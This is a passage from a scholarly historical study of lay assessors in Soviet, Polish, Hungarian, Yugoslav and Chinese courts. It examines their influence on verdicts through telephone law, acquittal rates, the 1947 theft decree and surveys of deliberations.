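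The assessors' influence is difficult to measure because judges could send cases back instead of deciding them. An assessor who refused to convict might have persuaded the judge to do this, and the records would then show neither an acquittal nor a disagreement. But sending a case back also let a judge who shared the assessor's doubts avoid the vote that the law entitled them both to cast.

### Telephone law and its figures

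Soviet citizens called informal instructions from party or state officials to judges on how to decide cases "telephone law". Thaman cites two figures on how common it was from Gordon Smith's *Reforming the Russian Legal System*. In a 1988 survey of 120 judges, 60 said that a party or government official had approached them within the past year with a suggestion about a particular case. A separate study estimated that party officials intervened in 10 to 12 per cent of all cases.

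The survey counted judges who had received at least one suggestion, whether or not they followed it, rather than cases. The second figure is a share of cases, but it depends on what counts as intervention. Fletcher came across two very similar numbers in 1989, which may be the source of the range. The Soviet press had reported that party officials spoke to the judge in about 10 per cent of cases. The chief judge of the Leningrad court accepted that figure but insisted that the callers in his city were only curious. Gleb Changuli, a law professor in Kiev, put the share in his region at about 12 per cent and said that judges were expected to take the advice.

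The two figures are hard to reconcile. If each of the 120 judges heard, for illustration, 300 cases a year, intervention in 10 per cent of cases would mean 3,600 approaches. If only half of the judges received any, those 60 would have averaged 60 a year each, more than one a week. The survey would fit equally well with one approach to each of the 60 judges, or one case in 600. Either officials concentrated their calls on certain judges, or the judges under-reported them, or the higher estimate includes many calls that the judges did not regard as suggestions.

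Lawyers who had emigrated gave a milder account. According to *The Bolshevik experience*, they said judges rarely received instructions in individual non-political cases and instead took their cue from "the way the wind was blowing". Party officials met regularly with the police, the Procuracy and the courts to plan campaigns against particular crimes. During a campaign against bribery, one defence lawyer said privately that anyone with a bribery case might as well give up. Assessors read the same newspapers as the judge, so a campaign could influence all three members of the court without direct instructions.

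For *Soviet Politicians and Criminal Prosecutions*, Solomon (1987) interviewed about 50 émigré lawyers and found that the party officials who supervised legal agencies seldom involved themselves in individual cases. When party secretaries did intervene, it was usually to protect someone, such as a manager who had broken the law for the sake of the enterprise or a person whose prosecution would embarrass the party. Some also intervened for purely personal reasons. Until Khrushchev's time, secret party rules allowed the secretaries to screen prosecutions of party members, and they went on doing so informally from 1964 to 1984. Legal officials sometimes resisted.

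Protection of this kind often kept a case from reaching court. Dowling describes a study that researchers from the Procuracy's own institute completed in 1966 on thefts at a dairy in Orenburg. The factory caught two women stealing, but they were never charged. Their co-workers knew that one was married to a local police chief and the other to the director of a large enterprise. Assessors could not influence such cases, however independent they were.

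Émigré lawyers may have understated party interference because they would not have heard most of the calls that judges received. Judges surveyed in 1988 may have overstated it, since the press was attacking the courts and they had a reason to blame the party. The safest conclusion is that direct orders were common enough for most judges to know of them but decided only a minority of trials. Party officials did not need to call very often because they could end a judge's career. *Soviet Criminal Justice Under Stalin* (Solomon 1996) traces this broader dependence to Lenin's time, when local party officials already had authority over judges, investigators and procurators.

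### Why acquittals vanished

Judges had another reason to convict, even when no official cared about the case. Their superiors rated them by the "stability" of their sentences, meaning the share that higher courts left standing. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports that courts in independent Ukraine continued to evaluate judges by comparing the number of sentences they passed with the number overturned on appeal.

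Counting reversals against judges discourages acquittals if higher courts overturn acquittals more often than convictions. To use invented percentages, suppose a judge hears 100 cases a year and higher courts overturn 2 per cent of convictions and 40 per cent of acquittals. Convicting everyone would produce about two reversals. Acquitting the ten most doubtful defendants would raise the expected number to about six, even if all ten were innocent. The professional judges who heard procurators' protests against acquittals were part of the same system.

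Solomon (1987), in *The Case of the Vanishing Acquittal*, attributes the fall in acquittals after Stalin's death to judges' and prosecutors' fear that their superiors would hold them accountable for cases that could not be sustained. An acquittal implied that the investigator, the procurator who approved the indictment and the judge who sent the case to trial had all made a mistake. Dowling dates the pressure earlier, to Stalin's last years. A Leningrad lawyer quoted in *The Bolshevik experience* said that party officials frowned on too many acquittals, and by 1989 Western experts put the acquittal rate at about 1 per cent.

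Even sending a case back counted against the police and investigators. In a report for 1966, the procurator of the Moscow region rated those in the district that included Izmalkovo poorly, citing unsolved crimes, late investigations and cases that courts had returned to them. A conviction with a mild sentence was often the easiest result for everyone except the defendant. The Kharkiv group describes Ukrainian judges who chose this outcome, hoping that neither side would appeal.

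Acquittals had once been more common. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes a lawyer named Zolotukhin who says that Soviet courts acquitted 7 per cent of defendants in 1937. This figure needs checking against court records, since lenient justice is unlikely in that year. If it is even roughly right, the assessors evidently did not prevent the later fall in acquittals, and the make-up of the bench cannot explain it, because the ordinary trial court had the same bench of three in 1937 and in the 1980s.

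Acquittals did not recover when the assessors left. Russia's 2001 criminal procedure code abolished the mixed court, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) later put the acquittal rate at 0.36 per cent, although Russian juries acquit far more often. The Endowment describes judges, prosecutors and police settling matters together before a case comes to court.

Assessors faced none of these career pressures. A machinist who sat for two weeks a year had no stability figure to protect and should have been the freest member of the court. But the judge needed only one of the two assessors to agree, and could argue persuasively that a higher court would probably overturn an acquittal and that the defendant might then receive a harsher sentence at the second trial. Many assessors later said they had deferred to judges in general, and one who gave way to this argument may have been trying to help the accused.

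The consequences of so few acquittals became public in the 1980s. Thaman cites the case of Mikhasevich, who killed 33 women in the Vitebsk region of Belarus. Courts had convicted twelve innocent people of his crimes, and the state had executed at least one of them. If these were ordinary three-member courts, at least one assessor voted for each conviction.

### Courts that sat without assessors

The government sent the cases that mattered most to Stalin to bodies in which no lay judge had a vote. Four of these bodies handled political cases in the 1930s, and many of those cases came from the NKVD, the interior ministry that ran the political police.

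| Body | Who decided | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Special collegia, from 1934 | Judges of the regional courts | Heard cases that the NKVD had investigated |
| Troikas, 1937–38 | Usually the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and a procurator | Passed sentence on papers, without the accused present |
| Special Board | Senior NKVD officials, with a procurator attending | Sent people to exile or camps, without defence lawyers or appeals |
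| Military Collegium of the Supreme Court | Professional military judges | Held the Moscow show trials and many closed trials |

The troikas did most of their work under NKVD order 00447, which *Political and Criminal Charges in Soviet Karelia During the Great Terror* describes as the basis of the purges from August 1937. The Special Board could at first impose up to five years on anyone it considered "socially dangerous", and the limit later rose to ten and then twenty-five. The special collegia, by contrast, belonged to the regular courts, but had little prestige there. Solomon (1987), in *Soviet Criminal Justice and the Great Terror*, found that the Smolensk collegium heard cases in a hallway, and that some members of the court called it a dumping ground for their least competent colleagues.

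Stalin's use of extrajudicial bodies such as the troikas is only weak evidence that he did not trust assessors to convict, because these bodies also avoided ordinary judges, defence lawyers and appeals, and the troikas decided cases without the defendants present. Speed and secrecy explain most of their use. Officials also moved cases away from the courts for non-political reasons, as they did with home brewing in the 1920s.

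The show trials are a bigger problem for the idea that assessors were there to make the courts look democratic. When the Military Collegium tried sixteen people in August 1936, including Stalin's former allies Zinoviev and Kamenev, the organisers filled the hall with selected NKVD employees and about thirty foreign journalists and diplomats. The prosecution offered only confessions as evidence, and the state executed the defendants within a day of the verdict. Stalin's officials wanted to persuade the public and foreign governments that the defendants were traitors. They could easily have seated workers as judges to give the verdict a popular appearance, but they chose military lawyers.

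### Political trials with assessors on the bench

The government abolished the Special Board in 1953, after Stalin's death, and political defendants came before courts with assessors more often. One of them was the poet Joseph Brodsky, whom a Leningrad court tried in 1964 for "parasitism", the offence of living without socially useful work. *The Bolshevik experience* reports that the first laws against it, which Khrushchev promoted in 1957, let a meeting of local residents banish a "parasite". Jurists objected, and a 1961 decree gave the Russian republic's courts jurisdiction, with sentences of two to five years of exile and compulsory labour. At least 600 people were convicted in the first six months, and more than half of them got four or five years.

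Fletcher notes that Brodsky was writing poems and translating at the time. The journalist Frida Vigdorova took notes at the hearings, and her record circulated in typescript and then abroad. In its most famous passage, the judge, Savelyeva, asks who has ranked Brodsky among the poets. He replies that nobody has, and asks who ranked him among the human race. Savelyeva had two assessors beside her, but the exchanges that made the trial notorious are between her and Brodsky. The court gave him five years, the most the decree allowed.

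Two years later the Supreme Court of the Russian republic tried the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, who had published satirical fiction abroad under pseudonyms. The court's chairman, Lev Smirnov, presided, again with two assessors. The government newspaper *Izvestia* had called the writers turncoats a month before the trial. Both men pleaded not guilty to anti-Soviet propaganda, and the court sentenced Sinyavsky to seven years in a labour camp and Daniel to five. To acquit them, the two assessors would have had to outvote the republic's most senior judge and contradict the national press.

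These trials are good evidence that assessors did not protect political defendants, but much weaker evidence about what happened in theft and assault cases. According to Dowling, intellectuals in the 1960s often complained that ordinary criminals had a better chance of a fair trial than anyone facing a political charge. Kaminskaya took on dissidents' cases knowing that she would lose them.

### Signs that assessors restrained judges

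Some evidence from the early Soviet years suggests that assessors did influence the courts. Kamalova, a legal historian in Chelyabinsk, studied the courts of the Urals in the 1920s and concluded that assessors placed some restraint on arbitrariness in court. Her conclusion deserves weight because she worked from local archives, while many of the dismissive accounts rely on reputation. It also fits the period, when many judges had little legal training and could not intimidate two workers with their learning.

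Kamalova also found that officials chose assessors mainly for party membership and worker or peasant origins, with education secondary. But only a small share of the rural Tatar assessors were party members, so practice could fall far short of that aim. A party member might still restrain arbitrary judging, though in a different way from an independent citizen. He or she might insist on party policy when a judge was too lenient or too friendly with local traders, which would not necessarily help the defendant.

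The Insider quotes an account from early 1918 in the memoirs of Sergei Kobyakov, a lawyer trained under the tsars. He recalled respectable old ladies among the assessors whom a defence counsel could win over with "a few touching phrases". Kobyakov had some reason to praise the eloquence of the old bar, but a lawyer would aim a speech at the assessors only if he believed their votes counted. Seventy years later, Fletcher met nobody in Kiev who said that they did.

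Leniency alone does not prove that assessors influenced a verdict or sentence. A law of August 1932 made the theft of collective property punishable by death or ten years in a camp, and courts convicted many people under it the following winter. According to Solomon, the Supreme Court of the Russian republic overturned large numbers of bad convictions from the summer of 1933 until well into 1935. It had earlier confirmed only nine of 72 death sentences from a court in Tyumen. Professional judges corrected these cases on review, and some of the convictions they overturned had come from courts with a lay majority.

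### Who softened the theft decree of 1947

The theft decree that Stalin's government issued on June 4, 1947 offers the best chance to see whether assessors tempered a harsh law. It set a minimum sentence of seven years for stealing state property and five for stealing from a collective farm, however small the amount. *Reasoning with Stalin on Zero Tolerance*, a chapter by the economist Paul Gregory, uses Soviet archives to trace its enforcement. The authorities prosecuted half a million people in the remaining months of 1947, and courts convicted about a quarter of a million in each of the next two years.

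Some courts did not follow the decree. The Ministry of Justice found that 6 per cent of those sentenced under it received less than five years, and some of these sentences were suspended. If the same share applied in 1948, about 15,000 people received less than the minimum that year. The ministry complained to Stalin of "unfounded deviations" from the penalties and blamed the judges, without mentioning assessors.

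That silence does not show who was responsible. The ministry would have complained about judges whichever member of the court had pushed for mercy, because it was answerable for them and could threaten their careers. It had no such power over a weaver serving as an assessor, who would return to her job the following week. The voting rule is firmer evidence, because in the ordinary courts at least one assessor must have supported each sentence below the minimum.

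A court gave a disabled war veteran seven years for taking two kilograms of bread from the bakery where he worked, and a war widow with a twelve-year-old child got seven years for a kilogram of rice. Under the same rule, at least one assessor voted for such a sentence wherever assessors sat. About 94 per cent of sentences under the decree were for five years or more, so most assessors did not, or could not, prevent harsh sentences for people very like themselves.

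The most ambitious attempt to soften the penalties came in April 1951, when the minister of justice, the procurator general and the chairman of the Supreme Court wrote jointly to Stalin. They listed these and other cases and proposed a one-year sentence for first-time petty theft. Their draft disappeared from the Central Committee's records, which Gregory takes to be Stalin's way of refusing. Relief came only after Stalin's death.

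In the trial courts, both judges and assessors had motives for leniency. Gregory notes that local judges might know the defendants or their families. Assessors came from the same factories and farms as the thieves and faced no punishment for voting for leniency, while the ministry was threatening lenient judges. Assessors plausibly supplied some of the pressure for leniency, or at least gave an excuse to judges who were reluctant to punish harshly.

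Researchers could test this with surviving court records, because the judge stayed on the bench while the assessors changed every week or two. If one judge's sentences for similar thefts varied with the pair of assessors more than chance would explain, the assessors were influencing the result. If the sentences stayed the same whichever assessors sat, the judges were probably responsible for the 6 per cent.

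## Surveys of assessors and judges in the Soviet Union and socialist Eastern Europe

Court files rarely show what the assessors thought, so in the 1960s researchers in several socialist countries began to question assessors and judges directly. In Poland they also had trainee judges secretly record what happened in the deliberation room.

The most useful figures for the Soviet Union come from a dissertation on criminal trials in the district and city courts, *Problems of Raising the Social Activity of People's Assessors* (Zarovneva, 1981). Galina Zarovneva, who worked at the Far Eastern State University, studied the courts of Primorye, the region around Vladivostok on the Pacific coast, to find out why some assessors took an active part in trials and others did not.

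### What assessors had read before they voted

Zarovneva gave questionnaires to 480 assessors and 100 judges, then interviewed 200 assessors and 50 judges to clarify the answers. She also examined the files of 150 criminal cases and the records of 50 pre-trial preparatory sessions. All 50 sessions took place between 1973 and 1975 in one Vladivostok court, where Zarovneva sat as an assessor during those years. She knew the work from experience, but she may have formed her ideas about passive assessors from a few colleagues.

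Assessors had the right to read the case file before the hearing, but only 7 per cent of them saw it several days in advance. Another 30 per cent saw it on the day of the hearing, and 47 per cent while the hearing was under way. Ten per cent never looked at it, and the remaining 6 per cent presumably gave no answer. Among those who saw the file, 91 per cent read only part of it. On these figures, about 403 of the 480 assessors saw the file, and about 36 read all of it.

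Jurors do not read a case file either, and many lawyers consider that a strength because jurors then decide on what they hear in court. Soviet assessors were in a weaker position because their trials centered on the file, which the judge already knew. An assessor who first opened the file halfway through the trial would have struggled to notice that a witness had changed her story or that the investigator had ignored another suspect.

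The courts' timetable probably explains some of this. With such short terms, many assessors must have first seen a case on the morning they arrived. Zarovneva found that assessors were usually more active when the same three people sat at both the preparatory session and the trial. She wanted courts to use the assessors' first days for preparatory sessions and their later days for trying the same cases. This could work only if the trial followed quickly, and she accepted that much depended on the time limits in the procedural code. She also wanted the ministry of justice to publish a guide to reading case files.

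### Disagreement that stayed hidden

Zarovneva's figures include 120 assessors who had disagreed with the judge. Of these, 38 per cent said they had kept their opinion to themselves and pretended to agree, because they considered the judge more competent. Thirty per cent said they had changed their opinion and joined the majority for fear of being isolated. The same person could have done both in different cases, so the share who had yielded in at least one of these ways is between 38 and 68 per cent.

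If the 120 came from the 480 who filled in the questionnaire, three assessors in four reported no disagreement with a judge. Perhaps most cases were clear. But assessors who had read only a few pages of the file during the trial would also have found it hard to form a different view from the judge's, and some may not have wanted to admit disagreeing.

In a court of three, an assessor is alone only if the other assessor sides with the judge, or seems to. Because so many assessors hid their opinions, some of the 36 who feared isolation may have given in to a majority that did not exist. Two assessors could both doubt the evidence, keep their doubts from each other and vote to convict. The rule that the judge speaks last could protect against this only if the assessors said what they thought before the judge spoke.

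Zarovneva distinguished persuasion from suggestion as two ways of bringing one person's opinion into line with the group's. Persuasion appeals to reason. An assessor at first doubts what the judge says, compares it with what he or she already knows, and accepts it only after checking it. Suggestion acts on the feelings and the will, through trust or pressure. Zarovneva thought that suggestion usually breached the equality between judge and assessors and could lead to a decision expressing only the judge's opinion.

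An onlooker who called assessors "nodders" could not have told the two apart, because an assessor nods in both cases. It is also hard to say which of the two the 38 per cent had experienced. Someone who has never read the criminal code has good reason to defer to a judge on whether a theft legally counts as robbery, but much less reason to defer on whether a witness is lying, because a law degree is little help with that. Zarovneva gave one figure for all these situations.

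A sociological theory of small groups predicts the same deference even without pressure from the judge. *Laikus és professzionális bírák viszonya a kevert bíróságban* (Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi 2017), a study of Hungarian assessors, takes the theory from the criminologist Sanja Kutnjak Ivković, who applied it to mixed courts. When members of a group differ in an ability that matters for their task, they expect more from whoever has it and tend to defer to that person. In a mixed court that ability is legal knowledge, which matters more than differences of age or sex. On this theory, even a modest and friendly judge, or one with no instructions from the party, will dominate two assessors.

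Zarovneva found that assessors who had served before and had experience of life and of deciding cases were more independent and less open to suggestion. Assessors who did no public work outside the court were the least active. Only a quarter of assessors belonged to the working groups of the councils of people's assessors, which organised assessors' activities outside the hearings. Those who took part in such activities used their rights more fully at trial. Confident people may have been more willing to join, so this does not prove that the councils made assessors bolder.

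Zarovneva also warned against choosing candidates merely because they followed orders well, since a habit of obedience at work could carry over into court. This was a serious risk under the Soviet system of nomination, because a factory meeting that picked its most reliable worker could unintentionally send the court a nodder.

### Why sentences caused more argument than guilt

Zarovneva concluded from her work on deliberations and separate opinions that assessors were more active when the court set the punishment than when it decided guilt. She explained this by a finding from social psychology that people in groups conform more on complicated questions. Deciding guilt required the court to weigh the evidence and fit it to an article of the code, but most adults have some opinion on whether a first-time thief with two children should go to prison.

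Disagreeing about guilt was also riskier than disagreeing about the sentence, because a vote to acquit challenged everyone who had brought the case to trial, while asking for a shorter sentence did not. The court could also compromise on a sentence. If the judge proposed four years and the assessors wanted two, all three could sign a judgment for three, and the file would not record the disagreement.

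### How disagreement shrinks before the vote

Zarovneva counted people who had disagreed with a judge but gave no rates per case, so her survey cannot show how often assessors outvoted judges. An example with assumed rates can show how little of the assessors' disagreement might remain by the time they voted.

If each assessor disagrees with the judge in 25 per cent of cases, independently of the other, at least one will disagree in about 44 per cent of cases, but both will disagree in only 6.25 per cent (0.25 × 0.25). The judge is outvoted only when both disagree and both hold out. If an assessor who disagrees holds out only a third of the time, that happens in about 0.7 per cent of cases (0.0625 × ⅓ × ⅓). In a court that tries 500 cases a year, at least one assessor would disagree with the judge in about 219 cases, and the judge would be outvoted in three or four.

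Real assessors were probably not independent of each other. Two machinists may both distrust the same witness or find the same sentence harsh. Shared views would raise both figures. Two assessors who always thought and acted alike would disagree with the judge together in 25 per cent of cases and outvote him in about 8 per cent. An assessor who finds an ally also has less reason to fear isolation and should hold out more often.

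### Would six assessors have been braver than two?

To reduce this pressure to conform, Zarovneva suggested having up to six assessors on the bench, perhaps starting with trials for especially grave crimes. She cited research by the Soviet psychologist K. P. Sopikov on conformity and group size.

Zarovneva revived the proposal for larger panels that Avrakh had opposed in 1960. Avrakh had defended the existing verdicts and argued that falling crime made "cumbersome" panels unnecessary and that appeals already kept court practice uniform. Zarovneva was more concerned with how the court reached its verdicts, and by then she could cite experimental psychology to support the proposal.

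At the assumed rates, an assessor who disagrees with the judge on a bench of one judge and two assessors has a like-minded colleague 25 per cent of the time. With six assessors, the chance of at least one such colleague rises to 76 per cent, but outvoting the judge would take four assessors instead of two. If assessors still gave way two times in three, the judge would lose in about 0.06 per cent of cases, a tenth as often as with two assessors. If having allies stopped them from giving way at all, he would lose in 3.8 per cent.

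Assessors on a larger bench would therefore have disagreed openly more often. They would have outvoted the judge more often only if having allies made them much bolder, or if they tended to think alike.

### Hidden observers in Polish courts

The best evidence from inside a socialist deliberation room comes from Poland, where the Institute of Legal Sciences of the Polish Academy of Sciences ran a large study of people's assessors between 1964 and 1967. In ordinary Polish trials, as in Soviet ones, two assessors sat with a professional judge. Zawadzki and Kubicki, who directed the study, summarise it in *L'élément populaire et le juge professionnel dans la procédure pénale en Pologne* (1972). They combined questionnaires with observation because they did not want to rely on what assessors said about themselves.

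In 1965, trainees near the end of their judicial training observed 257 hearings and deliberations in Poland. Polish law kept deliberations secret, but the trainees were already in the room as clerks. Their reports left out the name of the court and anything else that could identify a case. According to *Lay Judges in the Polish Criminal Courts* (Pomorski, 1975), neither the judges nor the assessors knew they were being studied. The trainees' hopes of becoming judges may have affected their view of who was leading a discussion, but unlike the judges and assessors, they had no reason to exaggerate their own influence.

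Zawadzki and Kubicki sorted the deliberations into four types.

| What happened in the deliberation room | Share of deliberations |
|---|---|
| The judge announced a decision and ignored the assessors | 20.6% |
| The judge kept to some of the forms but proposed a solution at the start and imposed it | 31.1% |
| The judge asked for proposals, and the assessors left the decision to the judge | 8.0% |
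| All three discussed the case, and the assessors gave their views before hearing the judge's | 40.3% |

In the first three types, which made up 59.7 per cent of deliberations, the judge in effect decided alone. The assessors' passivity was clearly the cause in only 8 per cent of deliberations, and far more often the judge had left them little to do. Training assessors to be braver, as Soviet jurists wanted, would have made little difference when the judge opened the deliberation by announcing the verdict.

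The assessors nevertheless clearly influenced almost 40 per cent of the judgments. They outvoted the judge in 16 cases, or about 6 per cent, and the judge wrote a separate opinion in only four of those. Counting separate opinions would therefore have identified only a quarter of the cases in which the judge was outvoted, and even a complete count of those cases would have included only about a sixth of the judgments the assessors influenced.

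Pomorski describes a deliberation in which the assessors influenced the sentence without outvoting the judge. They wanted a suspended sentence, but the judge objected that she had suspended many sentences recently and that her superiors would criticise her for leniency. The assessors, who had no record to protect, persuaded her, and the court's decision was unanimous.

Polish judges were outvoted about nine times as often as the judge in the example with assumed rates. Disagreement over the sentence, which arose in more than half of the deliberations, explains much of the difference. When they disagreed, the assessors usually wanted a milder punishment than the judge did, so both often opposed the judge in the same direction. Disputes about guilt were rare, as in Zarovneva's study. Pomorski reports that when assessors influenced the result, they helped the defendant about three times in four.

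Although Polish assessors were lenient in some cases, courts that included them gave much heavier sentences than judges sitting alone for brawling, assault, attacks on officials and theft of private property. Contrary to the official view, assessors also tended to believe that stealing from a person deserved a harsher punishment than stealing social property. This makes it more plausible that Soviet assessors had pressed for mercy under the theft decree of 1947, although a Polish assessor in 1965 risked much less.

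Appeal courts sometimes supported assessors who held out. In another analysis, limited to cases with a separate opinion, the appeal court sided with the assessors 42 per cent of the time, so a judge who warned two assessors that a higher court would reject their sentence could easily have been wrong.

### What judges and assessors said about each other

The Polish researchers also sent questionnaires to 400 judges, 400 prosecutors and 400 defence lawyers. Of the judges who replied, 46 per cent believed that assessors had no influence on verdicts. Most prosecutors (73 per cent) and defence lawyers (85 per cent) thought that assessors only rarely influenced verdicts. The overwhelming majority of assessors, however, claimed that their influence was substantial and beneficial.

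The observations suggest that assessors influenced about two cases in five, which is more than most of the lawyers believed and less than the assessors thought. The judges' figure is also weak because only about a quarter of them, some 46 people, answered. But many judges had seen hundreds of deliberations, while prosecutors and defence lawyers had never seen one. A judge who had given way after a discussion may have remembered the result as his own decision.

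A quarter of the judges thought that assessors made the court more independent. If superiors criticised a lenient sentence, the judge could reply that the assessors had outvoted him. One judge in his thirties, a party member, said that an assessor "does not care about criminal policy" and was therefore totally independent. About 80 per cent of the assessors said that judges felt answerable mainly to the law, the appeal court and public opinion, while they themselves felt answerable to their own conscience.

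Even an assessor who said little was useful to a judge if the judge could blame the assessor for a sentence. This kind of cover differs from the one in the facade theory because it protected judges from the state's own officials.

The assessors' independence was limited, however, because the president of each Polish court assigned them to cases by name. Pomorski notes that judges took advantage of this. If judges could request agreeable assessors, they had less need to dominate the others.

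### Hungary, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia

Hungarian assessors appear more passive than Polish ones. In the 1960s the sociologist Kálmán Kulcsár surveyed 1,223 people and concluded that assessors seldom contributed to the judgment. Badó and colleagues have recalculated some of his figures. About 54 per cent of the assessors had never disagreed with the judge. Of those who had, 64 per cent rarely or never said so. Altogether, about three-quarters had never disagreed or never expressed their disagreement.

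Kulcsár traced much of this to officials' general preference for older, retired assessors who would not disturb the judge's work. Badó and colleagues add a political reason. Hungary's communists had introduced assessors in 1949 largely to monitor judges from the old regime, and by the 1960s they had replaced many of those judges with loyal ones. Assessors continued to sit in court but no longer served that political purpose.

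The team repeated some of Kulcsár's questions in 2015 and 2016, under rules that had changed little. Of the assessors surveyed, 42 per cent said they had never disagreed with the judge, and about half had either never disagreed or never spoken up. The improvement is uncertain, because the new sample had only 348 assessors and was not nationally representative. Two-thirds of them had received an oral briefing from the judge but no case papers, so the problem Zarovneva found in Vladivostok persisted under democracy.

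In the later survey, some 84 per cent of the Hungarian assessors said that their opinions counted in the decision, but about 70 per cent of the 109 judges who replied said that the assessors' opinions counted for little or only sometimes. The two groups largely agreed on factual matters, such as whether the judge had briefed the assessors or asked for their opinion. Assessors seem to report what happened in court fairly reliably, and their own influence much less so. Zarovneva's figures on the case file therefore deserve more trust than assessors' estimates of their influence.

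Yugoslav jurists discussed the same passivity openly, though with less data. Stefanović-Zlatić (1969), in *Participation of Citizens in Adjudication*, wrote that because assessors sat passively, the presiding judge very often decided alone in effect. At the start of 1968 Yugoslavia's ordinary courts had 50,789 assessors, but only 16 per cent worked directly in production. Most of those who sat were pensioners and housewives. Although the state said workers should judge, they lost their daily earnings when they came to court, and some courts in Bosnia paid assessors nothing.

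Some Yugoslav critics wanted to abolish the assessors, arguing that the state now had enough politically reliable lawyers. Others wanted to strengthen their role, and one proposal would have seated four or six assessors beside three judges on appeal. Stefanović-Zlatić supported keeping assessors and using them in all appeals, but gave no rates of disagreement.

*Ears of the Deaf* (Kutnjak Ivković, 2015), a review of research on mixed courts, cites Křystufek's study *The Function of the Lay Judge in Czechoslovakia* alongside work on East Germany. The Polish and Hungarian surveys are better sources on rates of disagreement.

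### Why such critical findings could appear in print

These researchers needed official cooperation. In 1975 the justice department of the Primorye regional executive committee asked Zarovneva to review the work of the councils of assessors, and she presented her findings at a meeting of judges there. Her dissertation repeatedly quotes Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and calls the assessors a vivid example of genuine popular rule. She had good reasons to find that assessors did their job well, so her report that only 9 per cent of those who saw the file read all of it is more believable than praise would have been.

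But criticism did not always take courage, because Soviet law dissertations had to recommend improvements, and one on making assessors more active had to show that some were inactive. Avrakh had followed the same pattern twenty years earlier. Zarovneva may therefore have had a mild incentive to stress passivity, although that would hardly explain such lopsided figures.

The answers themselves, however, probably understate the share of assessors who hid their opinion, which may have been higher than 38 per cent. It is embarrassing to admit to having pretended to agree with a verdict, especially to a researcher who has worked with the local courts. Years later, though, assessors are likely to remember the serious disagreements, and they may have been either more or less willing to give way over small matters.

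Critical findings were acceptable partly because they did not challenge the principle of lay participation. *Citizen Participation in the Administration of Justice* (Borucka-Arctowa, 1976) describes public participation as fundamental to the development of socialist courts. A loyal scholar could treat passive assessors as a fault in how the law was applied, and blame poor training, careless selection or overbearing judges. Zawadzki and Kubicki did so in Poland. They reported that many lawyers and ordinary people regarded the assessors as a facade, but concluded from their own data that participation was by no means "decorative". They also published the finding that judges dominated 60 per cent of deliberations, so readers could draw a less favourable conclusion.

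Few people would have read Zarovneva's criticism in any case, since the summary of her dissertation had a print run of 100 copies. A government that cared only about appearances could let a hundred specialists know that assessors did not read the file, as long as newspapers kept praising the assessors.

Officials in democracies have interfered with such research too. When Badó and colleagues began their survey in democratic Hungary, the head of the national office that runs the courts stopped it, saying that the office's leadership had not known the questions. The office later allowed an online version, but few assessors completed it, whereas Kulcsár had surveyed more than three times as many people under a one-party state.

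Censorship probably did the most harm by restricting which questions researchers asked. Zarovneva asked why assessors gave way to judges, and attributed it to the judge's competence, the fear of isolation and habits of obedience. Her published findings do not cover whether party officials had told the judge what to do. An assessor who deferred to a judge acting on party instructions would appear in her figures as someone who respected professional knowledge.

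## Fieldwork in Chinese courts

China adopted the Soviet form of court and still uses it, and a court in western China gave access to an outside researcher, Xin He. *"Democratizing" Courts in an Authoritarian Polity* (Miao 2021) recounts that communist courts in the rural strongholds of the 1930s usually seated two lay people with one judge. When Xin He did the fieldwork for *Double Whammy*, Chinese law gave assessors the same rights as judges and required majority votes to decide cases, and the ruling party controlled the judges' careers. His findings are therefore useful evidence of what may have happened in Vladivostok or Kiev. The comparison is limited because Chinese courts paid assessors for each case and people could apply for the post, whereas Soviet assessors kept their ordinary wages and could not nominate themselves.

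The institution had nearly disappeared in the meantime. After Mao's death the government rebuilt the courts around trained lawyers, and the 1982 constitution no longer required lay participation. Peng Xiaolong (2011), in *The Revival and Practice of the People's Assessor System*, dates the revival to 1998. Peng finds this puzzling, because the Supreme People's Court was trying to make judges more professional that same year, and because the courts pushed for a reform meant to supervise them. Peng found that in practice assessors were most useful as extra staff, mediators and sources of specialist knowledge. By 2013 China had about 87,000 assessors, and they sat in more than 71 per cent of the cases that required a panel of at least three.

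### A month at Court W

Xin He used personal connections to gain access to a district court in Shaanxi province, which the study calls Court W, and spent a month there in 2012. The plan was to observe assessors at trials and in deliberation, but they rarely spoke at trials and the court held few deliberations, so interviews became the main source. Xin He talked privately with all 11 assessors who came to the court that month, eight judges who had worked with assessors, and the official who ran the assessors' office. To find out whether Court W was unusual, Xin He also telephoned judges in 11 other provinces and cities, from Jilin in the north-east to the island of Hainan.

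The 11 assessors interviewed were people whom the court kept calling. Anyone who had quarrelled with the judges and stopped coming was missing from the sample, so the interviews probably overstate how obedient the 42 assessors on the court's list were. The interviews are a better guide to the assessors who heard cases. Court W was also poor. It depended partly on litigation fees and fines, and every payment to an assessor left less money for its other expenses.

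### How the court filled its bench

By law, the court and the local justice authorities chose the assessors together, and the local people's congress confirmed them. In practice the court made the final choice, picking the 42 from 83 applicants. In earlier years too few people had applied, and many of the first assessors were relatives or friends of the judges. Thirty-two of the 42 were women and 20 were party members. The court paid 35 yuan a case when the average city resident earned about 60 yuan a day, and most of those interviewed had taken the work mainly for the money. One retired assessor said two hours on the bench paid for food and fruit.

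The rules called for a random draw for each case. Instead, an administrator telephoned people on the list and stopped calling those who had been unavailable a couple of times. Some judges asked for particular assessors. The records listed 19 of the 42 assessors as busy, pregnant or sick. Three of the others sat in more than 100 cases each in 2011, and the busiest sat in 139, about one every other working day. Miao cites a study that found a similar pattern outside Shaanxi, at a court in Sichuan province where eight of 54 assessors heard 61 per cent of the cases between 2004 and 2006 and five heard none.

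Frequent service gave these assessors experience, which had made Soviet assessors in the Vladivostok survey more independent. But at Court W it also made them dependent on the judges for their next invitation, so they had much more to lose than Soviet assessors did. One assessor suspected that judges kept assessors out of deliberations to hide corruption. When Xin He asked why he had not told the court president, the assessor said he wanted to keep his appointment for a few more years.

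The judges needed assessors to fill seats. A judge sitting alone had three months to finish a simple case, after which the law required a panel of three. Court W's administrative division had only three judges, one of whom was its head and did not hear cases. With two assessors on the panel, one judge could handle the case while the others worked on their own. The need for labour was a much stronger motive here than in the Soviet courts of the 1920s, because Chinese law required three people for many cases that the courts would have preferred to assign to one judge.

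### Silence in court and signatures afterwards

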